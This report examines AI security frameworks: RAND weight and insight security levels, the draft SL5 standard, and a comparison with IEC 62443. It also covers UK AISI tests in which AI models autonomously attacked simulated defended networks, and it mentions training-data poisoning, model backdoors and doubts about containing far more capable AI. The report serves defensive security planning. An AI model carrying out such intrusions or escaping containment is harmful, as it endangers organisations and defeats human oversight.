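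According to RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, companies can now use proven technology to build highly secure data centres for running models. The design uses one-way data links and mathematically verified components. Its limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for many purposes, including popular chatbots, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

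### Where the experts disagreed

The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the authors describe the scores as a "center of mass" rather than a calculated mean. They rejected an estimate only if known cases contradicted it.

Averaging the experts' views hides the most disagreement at the top two levels, where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about the benchmarks for RAND SL1 and RAND SL2. They differed over details at RAND SL3. For the top two levels, some thought the RAND SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Experts on either side would consider a benchmark between these positions wrong.

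They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They debated limits on output heatedly too. Supporters saw the limits as a powerful safeguard that would put little burden on legitimate users, while opponents thought they would be both ineffective and harmful. A company could test part of this dispute by measuring how much output its researchers need.

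RAND describes its benchmarks as preliminary, and as neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. It expects the AI-specific measures to change rapidly, and warns that the feasibility of social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks could change very quickly. It assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, so a company whose own government might seize its weights would have a much harder task.

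The report doesn't describe any trial in which a company built one of the benchmark systems and attackers of the matching class tried to steal the weights. The benchmarks do require companies to test themselves. At RAND SL3, an elite outside team receives employee login details, the system's design and its code, and then tries to break in. The team must have "substantial funding", but the benchmark doesn't specify an amount or how long the test should last. A test by three people over two weeks could therefore count as a test of RAND SL3, even though an OC3 operation may involve ten professionals, several months and $1 million.

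## The SL5 standard and the use of RAND's levels by AI developers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has started to turn RAND's top level into a full standard. It published a draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026, with contributions from security engineers from leading AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head, though those listed do not necessarily endorse the contents.

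The draft keeps RAND's OC5 attacker and RAND's cautious wording for the top level. It extends RAND's protection beyond the weights to research, software, and a model's inputs and outputs, and it covers tampering and outages as well as theft. It is meant mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research.

### How the standard is built

The draft adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, many of which have blanks for the organisation to fill in. One control, for example, calls for vestibules with two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. SP 800-53 lets the organisation choose where to put them, but the task force specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. The task force also adds guidance specific to AI, so a company that already uses the catalogue can see what is new.

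The June update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls in 10 families. Eleven cover protecting systems and communications, nine cover supply chains, and configuration, device identification and programme management have only one each. For ten of the 43, the added guidance begins by referring the company to another NIST guide, on supply chain risk. The draft is deliberately incomplete, as a company would also need most of the controls in existing government baselines. The task force has not yet mapped those to RAND SL5.

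The task force started with these controls because they take years to put in place. It wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Six months is enough time to change password rules but not to construct a shielded building or redesign a chip.

The facilities follow parts of the US rules for rooms where agencies handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Wireless devices are banned, and shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out of the equipment. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or 15 if it is locked away.

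The hardware requirements mostly concern AI chips. A chip must prevent its host computer from reading the chip's memory, and it must run only code with an approved digital signature. Companies have to ask for these features while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation depends on the computer's main processor.

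The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, separate from RAND's security levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, depending on their level. The company can use only sources that a private employer may lawfully consult, and the task force is unsure whether that is enough against a foreign intelligence service.

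### One control, from attacker to test

Control SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, shows how the draft derives something a tester can measure from an assumed attacker. The attacker here is an OC5 operation, and a company can't count on noticing every intrusion by one, so the control needs a limit that holds even when an intrusion goes unnoticed.

The company keeps its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside. Hardware at the boundary of each enclave must limit how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be useful.

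The draft lets the company set the cap. Suppose a model takes up 1 terabyte and an intruder might stay hidden for three years. If the intruder needs the whole file, the cap must be below about 10.6 kilobytes per second. RAND advises companies to assume that a tenth of the file could be enough, which lowers the cap to about 1 kilobyte per second for the entire enclave, or roughly 1,000 characters of English text per second.

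A company automating its research could easily need more. The draft suggests removing the model's working notes before sending out its answers, or sending out only a research plan for less capable models to carry out. If the output the company needs isn't much smaller than the model's weights, the cap does not work and the company needs other controls.

The evidence comes from exfiltration tests, which the catalogue requires at a frequency the company sets. A tester could send dummy data out of the enclave and time the transfer to check whether the cap works on that connection. Larger transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted drives, which the cap doesn't affect. For those, the company relies on physical safeguards and a rule that two people must approve critical operations on the weights, so a patient attacker would presumably target the two approvers.

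#### Who decides whether a company complies

The company's own chief security officer or a site security manager accredits the buildings. The draft leaves open whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It probably gives less, since the officer works for the company that pays for the building and wants to use it.

The company also decides which models need this protection and many of the details the standard leaves open. Two companies could follow the same control but set caps that differ by a factor of ten, depending only on how much of the file they think a thief needs. Some hardware checks are more specific. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company must test a sample to confirm, among other things, that the chips reject unsigned code.

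### When the asset is an idea

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a data cap does little to protect research know-how, which people can memorise or pass on by word of mouth. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attacker classes.

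The new list has 44 attack vectors, up from 38 for weights.

| Category | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
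| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| All | 38 | 44 |

The first four categories, which are mostly about breaking into computers, shrink from 15 methods to 10. The list grows mainly in methods that involve watching, listening and talking to people. RAND counts six methods as new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing information out of employees, learning from former employees, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information.

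Photographing a screen might be one small step in a long operation to steal weights, but it may be all an attacker needs to steal an insight. RAND's workshop participants thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design most language models use, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. This also helps weak attackers, and the experts rated several methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting what former employees know, as feasible even for an OC1 amateur.

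Someone who steals weights gets a single model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later builds, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Because a company can't confine its insights to one place, RAND replaces the enclave with compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people or devices hold all of it. At ISL3 a company formally classifies its information and divides its network. At ISL4 and ISL5, RAND expects isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. An AI coding assistant can undo the separation if it has access to the whole codebase and answers questions from anyone.

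A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level but its insights only at the second, because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. But the two assets overlap, since someone who steals the weights can learn some of the insights from them.

The evidence is thinner than for weights. Twenty experts took part, compared with 32 in 2024, and the report describes their ratings in two different ways. According to one chapter, the experts scored each method from 1 to 5. According to an earlier chapter, they answered yes or no, and RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale. If the second description is right, a high score means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would probably succeed.

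### Who sets the level and who checks it

Twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had published safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies describe how the companies will test their models for severe risks and what security and other safeguards they will apply. The companies wrote them voluntarily, so each chose its own targets.

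Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its 2025 framework. Nevo reports in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the framework set RAND SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, considers this far too low because RAND SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. According to Nevo, OpenAI's framework of the same year committed the company to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely, which left outsiders no stated level to criticise.

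A US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government make this choice instead of the companies. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and several security and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.

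| Scheme | What it specifies | Who chooses the target | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | A RAND level | The company | The company |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | No concrete measures, according to Nevo | The company | The company |
| SL5 standard | An attacker class and controls | The company | Its own security officers, for the buildings |
| RAND's insight levels | Attacker classes and example measures | The company | Nobody; RAND offers no compliance scheme |
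| US proposal (2026) | Hazard levels and required safeguards | Federal agencies | Independent examiners |

The table lists the companies as their own checkers because the proposal says that AI developers police their own safety and that outsiders usually get involved after something has gone wrong.

The proposed hazard levels, based on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, rank an AI model by the harm it could do, so they resemble the North American grid ratings more than RAND's scale. The agencies would still have to consider attackers when choosing safeguards, as NERC did for low-impact sites.

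Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, has suggested giving companies public benefits, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, once they reach a certain RAND level. Checking levels well would then matter much more, because a company could save money by overstating its own. RAND has studied seven US compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons on overseeing AI companies.

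### How secure the companies are now

No developer has reached RAND SL5, and public estimates for the best-known ones are around RAND SL3. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading companies were finishing RAND SL2 and moving towards RAND SL3. A few might have begun on RAND SL4, and some were much further behind. She stressed that no company had published its level.

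The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, who put both companies at or just below RAND SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. The difference matters because a company at RAND SL3 can likely stop a criminal syndicate, while a company below it may not be able to.

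The two estimates, 18 months apart, suggest modest progress at most, but they are hard to compare because Thiergart was describing the industry and the newspaper was describing two companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also notes that the level applies to the companies, while the warning is about their AI systems. RAND defined its levels for systems, and one company can have several systems. Its newest model might be on a well-guarded server while an older one is on a researcher's laptop.

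*3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, September 2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The break-in doesn't establish a RAND level, because getting into a company is not the same as reaching its model weights. But RAND classifies attackers by people and money, and three people with a capable model may now manage what used to take a larger team.

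### The case for a national programme

Nevo wants the US government to lead a two- to three-year "sprint" towards RAND SL5. Nevo argues that companies will not reach that level alone because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that don't.

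The programme's aim is to have the tools ready without necessarily using them. The government would pay for research on tamper-resistant chips and verified software, help companies screen their staff, and build small pilot data centres that run models but don't train them. It would later own full-scale facilities, which public-private partnerships would operate, much as they do the national laboratories.

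Nevo also proposes a test that the SL5 standard lacks. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. In some tests, the attackers would start with an employee's login. These teams could imitate an OC4 or OC5 attacker much more closely than a commercial tester can, although even they would not spend years and $1 billion on one exercise.

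Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) make part of the same case in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the security of leading AI companies is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions.

### Cost, speed and whether it can work

By Nevo's own estimate, the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nobody has built one, so any estimate is rough. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small pilot for running models securely, partly to find out what advanced security costs. Starting with a pilot seems right, since it could also show that a cheaper design is good enough.

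The effect on research may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. Thiergart doubts that AI companies can copy government practice, because clearances take too long, many technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. She thinks the strict compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would make researchers prohibitively unproductive. Yet RAND made compartmentalisation the main defence for insights, and its two highest levels restrict how researchers travel and talk to each other.

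The SL5 standard is meant to limit the disruption to research by keeping most of it outside the weight enclaves. Outside, experimental code can run in confined environments without a full human review. Research that needs the weights themselves has to happen inside, where every program must be tested and signed before it runs. This includes research into how a model works internally, some of which aims to make models safer. The draft may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the enclaves can't be connected and large transfers have to go by physical drive. The task force mentions a daily exchange of drives as one speculative solution.

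Nevo replies that creating the option doesn't slow anyone down, because a company would adopt the measures only when it needed them. This is less true of a workforce than of research on better chips, since a company that wants to be ready within six months has to screen people and reorganise their work well before that.

Some experts doubted in 2024 that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and several problems remain unsolved. According to the draft, no current method reliably detects training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. The draft also leaves open whether encryption can protect long-distance links against such an attacker, even with two devices from different suppliers in series. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that monitoring tools from ordinary office networks may not be able to handle the volume of data in an AI data centre.

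Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late. She also thinks no containment could hold a far more intelligent AI indefinitely, though it could delay it. She argues for going ahead because even partial success would make attacks much more expensive. Nevo likewise says each measure is worth having on its own. That makes the early steps easier to justify than the full facilities, because signed code and better screening would help against criminals and ordinary state operations even if RAND SL5 proved unattainable.

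## The industrial and AI levels applied to the same attackers

IEC SL 3 and RAND SL3 are easy to confuse because both scales rank security by the attacker it must resist and abbreviate "security level" to SL. The table places four attackers on both scales, any of whom could target the solvent plant or an AI company's weights.

| Attacker | IEC level if every attribute must match | IEC level if the attributes are upper limits | RAND class and level |
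|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with little money | None | IEC SL 4 | OC3, RAND SL3 |
| Ten-person extortion group | IEC SL 3 | IEC SL 3 | OC3, RAND SL3 |
| State agency's top-priority operation | IEC SL 4 | IEC SL 4 | OC5, RAND SL5 |
| One person directing a strong AI model | None | IEC SL 3 | Unclear, between OC1 and OC3 |

These placements assume that the insider is furious, that the extortion group knows industrial equipment and concentrates on one target, and that the person with the AI model is only moderately motivated. Changing any of these assumptions changes at least one cell.

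### An insider with little money

The angry engineer at the solvent plant does not match any IEC level exactly. If each level's attributes are upper limits, she belongs at IEC SL 4, but only because of her motivation. RAND would put an equally angry AI researcher in OC3, even one with very little money, because the researcher already has access to sensitive systems.

Both of them are dangerous because they have access, which is not one of the four IEC attributes. An assessor could count a valid password among the attacker's means, but logging in with one's own password is about as simple as means get. The engineer would therefore score lowest on means, even though her password is what lets her in.

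Assigning the researcher a higher level doesn't improve protection against her, because she can pass the stricter logins. RAND SL3 would hinder her, since employees at that level can no longer read the weights directly. RAND's attacker class is still coarse, as it includes both a researcher who can only run approved functions and one of the 20 people who may copy the weights.

### A ten-person extortion group

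RAND's upper limit for OC3 is ten people, so the group fits that class. Its means are sophisticated and its resources and motivation are moderate, so it belongs at SL 3 on the IEC scale. Both scales give the group the same number, but they cover different harms.

IEC SL 3 covers an attack in which the group freezes the operator's screen at the solvent plant and demands money to release it. If the group encrypted an AI company's servers, the company's RAND level would hardly matter, because RAND (2024) deals only with stolen or copied weights. RAND SL3 would matter if the group copied the weights and threatened to publish them. Paying the ransom would then do little to protect the company, since it couldn't check whether the group had deleted its copy.

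A group that knows office networks but has no experience with industrial controllers has generic skills, and no IEC level matches it exactly. It could still stop production by attacking the operator's computer. The IEC wording fits an AI company even less well, because knowledge of industrial control systems is of little use for stealing model weights. An assessor would have to read the requirement for such knowledge as knowledge of the target's own systems.

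The group's RAND class can also change during an attack. A gang running an indiscriminate OC2 operation may break into an AI company by chance, realise what it has found and stay for months. A company that had prepared only for OC2 would then be facing OC3.

### A state agency's top-priority operation

This attacker belongs at the top of both scales, IEC SL 4 and RAND SL5. IEC SL 4 also covers the agency's ordinary operations, which have a hundredth of the budget and which RAND puts in OC4.

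Level 4 is the easiest to misread because it is the highest level on the IEC scale but not on RAND's. A government buyer who knew only the IEC scale might accept RAND SL4 as the maximum. A system at RAND SL4 can likely thwart most ordinary state operations, but RAND does not claim it can thwart top-priority ones.

RAND also words its highest level more cautiously than the IEC does. Yet IEC SL 4 adds only six component requirements to IEC SL 3, while the draft SL5 standard calls for shielded buildings, redesigned chips and staff screening. RAND's caution seems the better guide to how much protection anyone can promise against this attacker.

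### One person directing a strong AI model

This person might have a few thousand dollars, ordinary computer skills and no helpers. The model supplies the expert knowledge and writes the tools. Neither scheme specifies whether a model's skill counts as the attacker's.

On the IEC scale, the person's means are sophisticated no matter who wrote the tools, but their resources are low, so no level matches exactly. Under the upper-limit reading, the sophisticated means rule out IEC SL 2, which puts the person at IEC SL 3. On RAND's scale, the headcount and budget fit OC1 or OC2, but the model may work like the experienced professionals of OC3. RAND's rule that a class's description overrides its name doesn't resolve this, because parts of the description conflict.

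### How the schemes differ

| | IEC 62443 | RAND's levels for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attributes | Means, resources, skills and motivation, in words | People, skill, time, budget, infrastructure and access, partly in figures |
| Motivation or priority | A separate attribute from IEC SL 2 upwards | Part of the class: one state can run both OC4 and OC5 operations |
| One level or seven | Seven, though owners may use a single number | One |
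| Harm to be prevented | Loss of control, altered data, outages, disclosure | Theft, copying or mimicry of the weights |
| Who sets the target | The asset owner, after a risk assessment | The AI company |
| Form of the requirements | Functions a system or component must have, listed by level | Benchmark measures, including buildings, staff and limits on outgoing data |
| Evidence of compliance | Certificates for products and development processes; assessments of sites | Tests by the company and outside teams; no certification scheme |

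How a framework treats motivation matters most to a defender with an unusual asset. An AI company, unlike the supplier of a controller, knows exactly what it is protecting and can consider how badly a particular government wants it. The company has to make that judgment to apply RAND's distinction between ordinary and top-priority operations.

A buyer of industrial equipment can get a certificate, but it shows only that an assessor found the required functions. A RAND level means that a system can likely stop a certain class of attacker, which is what the buyer would like to know, but nobody certifies systems against these levels.

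### A level vector for model weights

An AI company could describe the protection of its weights with an IEC level vector. The vector (4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1) is this reference's own example for a research zone that holds weights and faces state attackers, and neither IEC nor RAND recommends it. The table compares it with the vector for the solvent plant's safety zone.

| Requirement group | Plant safety zone | Weights zone | Reason for the level in the weights zone |
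|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 4 | An intruder may pose as a researcher |
| Use control | 3 | 4 | Most researchers need to run the model but not to copy it |
| System integrity | 3 | 3 | An intruder could alter the software that limits access |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 4 | The company can't undo a theft |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 4 | A remote thief has to get the weights across the zone's boundary |
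| Timely response to events | 3 | 3 | Copying terabytes takes time, so an early alarm can still help |
| Resource availability | 3 | 1 | Researchers can usually wait a day |

The plant and weights zones have nearly opposite priorities on confidentiality and availability. The German railway default, (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1), sets both at a low level, 1. Neither the plant's vector nor the weights zone's vector is stronger overall, since the weights zone is higher in four positions and lower in one.

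During a suspected break-in, the AI company can cut every connection to its research zone and investigate for a week. The solvent company can't do this to its plant, because the safety shutdown must keep working and the operator must still be able to monitor the tank.

Availability would need a higher level in a zone that serves customers. RAND assumes that common uses of these models require them to be highly available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. For such a zone, (4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 3, 3) would be more realistic. An AI company could run both zones and protect each differently, much as the solvent company separates its office from its safety system.

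#### What the vector shows

A company can be at RAND SL3 whether its model recovers from a flood of traffic within an hour or stays offline for a week. The level also doesn't show how well the company protects the model against a hidden backdoor. A company worried about backdoors would raise system integrity from 3 to 4 in the vector, where any reader could see the change.

A vector also shows partial progress. If a company has excellent login controls but hardly restricts outgoing data, the board can see where to spend next year's budget. But a vector is harder to write into a policy than a single level. A rule that a dangerous model needs RAND SL4 fits in one line and leaves less to negotiate.

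The vector would also need better underlying requirements. Part 3-3 has only three system requirements on confidentiality, so raising that position to 4 adds less protection than a reader might expect. Blocking all traffic except what the owner permits doesn't stop someone from sending the weights out slowly over a permitted connection. The SL5 draft addresses this by capping the rate of outgoing data.

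### What RAND's figures show

"Low" resources in the IEC definitions could reasonably include both OC1 and OC2, "moderate" could correspond to OC3, and "extended" to OC4 and OC5. On that reading, "extended" covers budgets from about $10 million to $1 billion. Two assessors could therefore agree that a zone needs IEC SL 4 while imagining attackers whose budgets differ by a factor of 100.

With RAND's figures, they would notice the disagreement. A company could also use the figures to plan a test by hiring ten professionals for several months, whereas "moderate resources" is too vague to plan from. Figures also make it easier to see when a level is out of date. If a $200 tool starts doing the work of a $1 million team, anyone can see that the budget for OC3 needs revisiting. "Sophisticated means" never becomes visibly outdated, because readers adjust its meaning without noticing.

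The figures are approximate. RAND describes its classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a group with $1.1 million doesn't suddenly acquire a state's abilities. The figures also measure an attacker's people and money rather than the damage it can cause. That damage depends on what the attacker can do with those resources, which AI models are changing quickly.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

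Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with a dedicated computer for privileged administration, protected internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. AISI gave the model nothing but an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

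AISI's earlier ranges contained a weakness for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers of Zero Energy left no intentional route in, so the models had to do original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
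| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold for much longer.

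The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, so the results don't reflect public use.
- No person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.

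On the other hand, the network had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old equipment, both of which help attackers in most companies. AISI also thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, the case that matters for the person in the table. The models worked alone, so a person directing one should in principle do at least as well.

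Twelve successes in twelve runs leave some uncertainty about the success rate. If the true rate under these conditions were only about 78%, all twelve runs would still succeed one time in 20. But the absence of defenders is a bigger limitation than the number of runs, because a model that works for 15 hours gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice it.

Another outside test supports the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score for the model in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is compatible with AISI's results if Irregular's targets were harder than AISI's, but "hardened" has no agreed meaning. This matters because OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" threshold if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a novel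 attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both Astra models.

### Results on simulated industrial systems

AISI has also tested models on Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it. The Decoder reports that the model got stuck in the simulated office network and never reached the industrial equipment, so this attempt did not test its ability to attack controllers.

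According to AISI, a newer version of the model was the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in six of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models began with access to them.

A success rate of three in ten sounds less modest for software that can try again than for a person. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. An attacker might not get ten attempts at a real plant, since a failed one could raise an alarm or stop the process.

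These results don't measure any IEC level, and Cooling Tower lacks defences, which makes it much easier than Zero Energy in at least that respect. For the solvent company, the most useful detail is the early failure, in which the office network delayed the model before it could touch a controller. A well-protected conduit is meant to cause that kind of delay. Zero Energy suggests that the delay is now shorter when nobody is monitoring.

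### Whether skill and money still measure danger

At the median cost per run, RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 pays for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy, which would take a little over three days one after another. The OC2 budget of $10,000 pays for 59 runs. RAND's 2024 assessment gave no single attack method the top score for either class, even against an average technology company, whereas the models took over part of a better-protected network from start to finish.

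RAND could keep its definitions, but it would have to choose whether the person's budget or the model's skill determines the class. If budget determines it, OC1 now includes attackers who can do things that RAND reserved for much larger operations. If skill determines it, the person moves up to OC3 and the OC1 budget no longer identifies an amateur.

The IEC scale loses more of its ability to distinguish attackers. A strong AI model can give almost anyone sophisticated means and may also supply knowledge of industrial systems. Only resources and motivation would then separate IEC SL 2 from IEC SL 3, because means and skills would no longer differ. If the attributes of IEC SL 2 are read as upper limits, the level would not cover any attacker with such a model, which is awkward for owners who followed the advice to treat it as a practical minimum.

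Real attacks have changed less than one might expect from the tests. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. So far they have exploited only familiar weaknesses, with tools that a typical attacker could already get. AI has made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC still considers established security practices worthwhile.

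Safeguards probably explain much of the gap between field and laboratory. The models AISI tested had none. Most criminals can't get the strongest models without safeguards, but someone who steals the weights can. A theft from an AI company could therefore make attackers of the solvent plant more capable, even if the thief had never heard of the plant.

Money still matters at the top of the scale. A model can't by itself put a trained spy into a company for years, provide legal cover or send armed people into a data centre. States pay for those things, and $168 doesn't replace them. Motivation also still seems useful as an attribute for ranking attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to fundamentally change their goals.

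Skill and money therefore still separate a state from other attackers, but they no longer reliably separate an amateur from a gang. For amateurs and gangs, more useful measures would be what access they start with, whether they can get a strong model without safeguards, and how long they can work before someone notices.

### Revising the attacker classes

Neither scheme appears to have a schedule or trigger for revising its attacker classes. IEC says it keeps the technical content of its publications under constant review, which would include the definitions. But the current edition of Part 3-3 is 13 years old, and the draft European amendment to Part 4-2 keeps the four attributes.

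RAND expected some attacks to become easier quickly, yet its 2026 report on algorithmic insights uses the same five classes it used in 2024. RAND could revise its figures more easily than IEC because it doesn't need national committees to vote. But companies and task forces have begun to build on the classes, and a company that had reached RAND SL3 would not welcome a new definition of OC3.

Owners can revise their own targets in the meantime, but they may not notice that the meaning of a class has changed. An owner who decided in 2020 to resist attackers with generic skills may read the same words in the specification today and conclude that nothing needs updating.

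Annual tests could keep the classes current. An institute such as AISI could give models the budget of each RAND class, run them against the same defended network and publish how far they got. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. If the NCSC is right, the five-year cycle on which ISA and IEC aim to update their standards is probably too slow.
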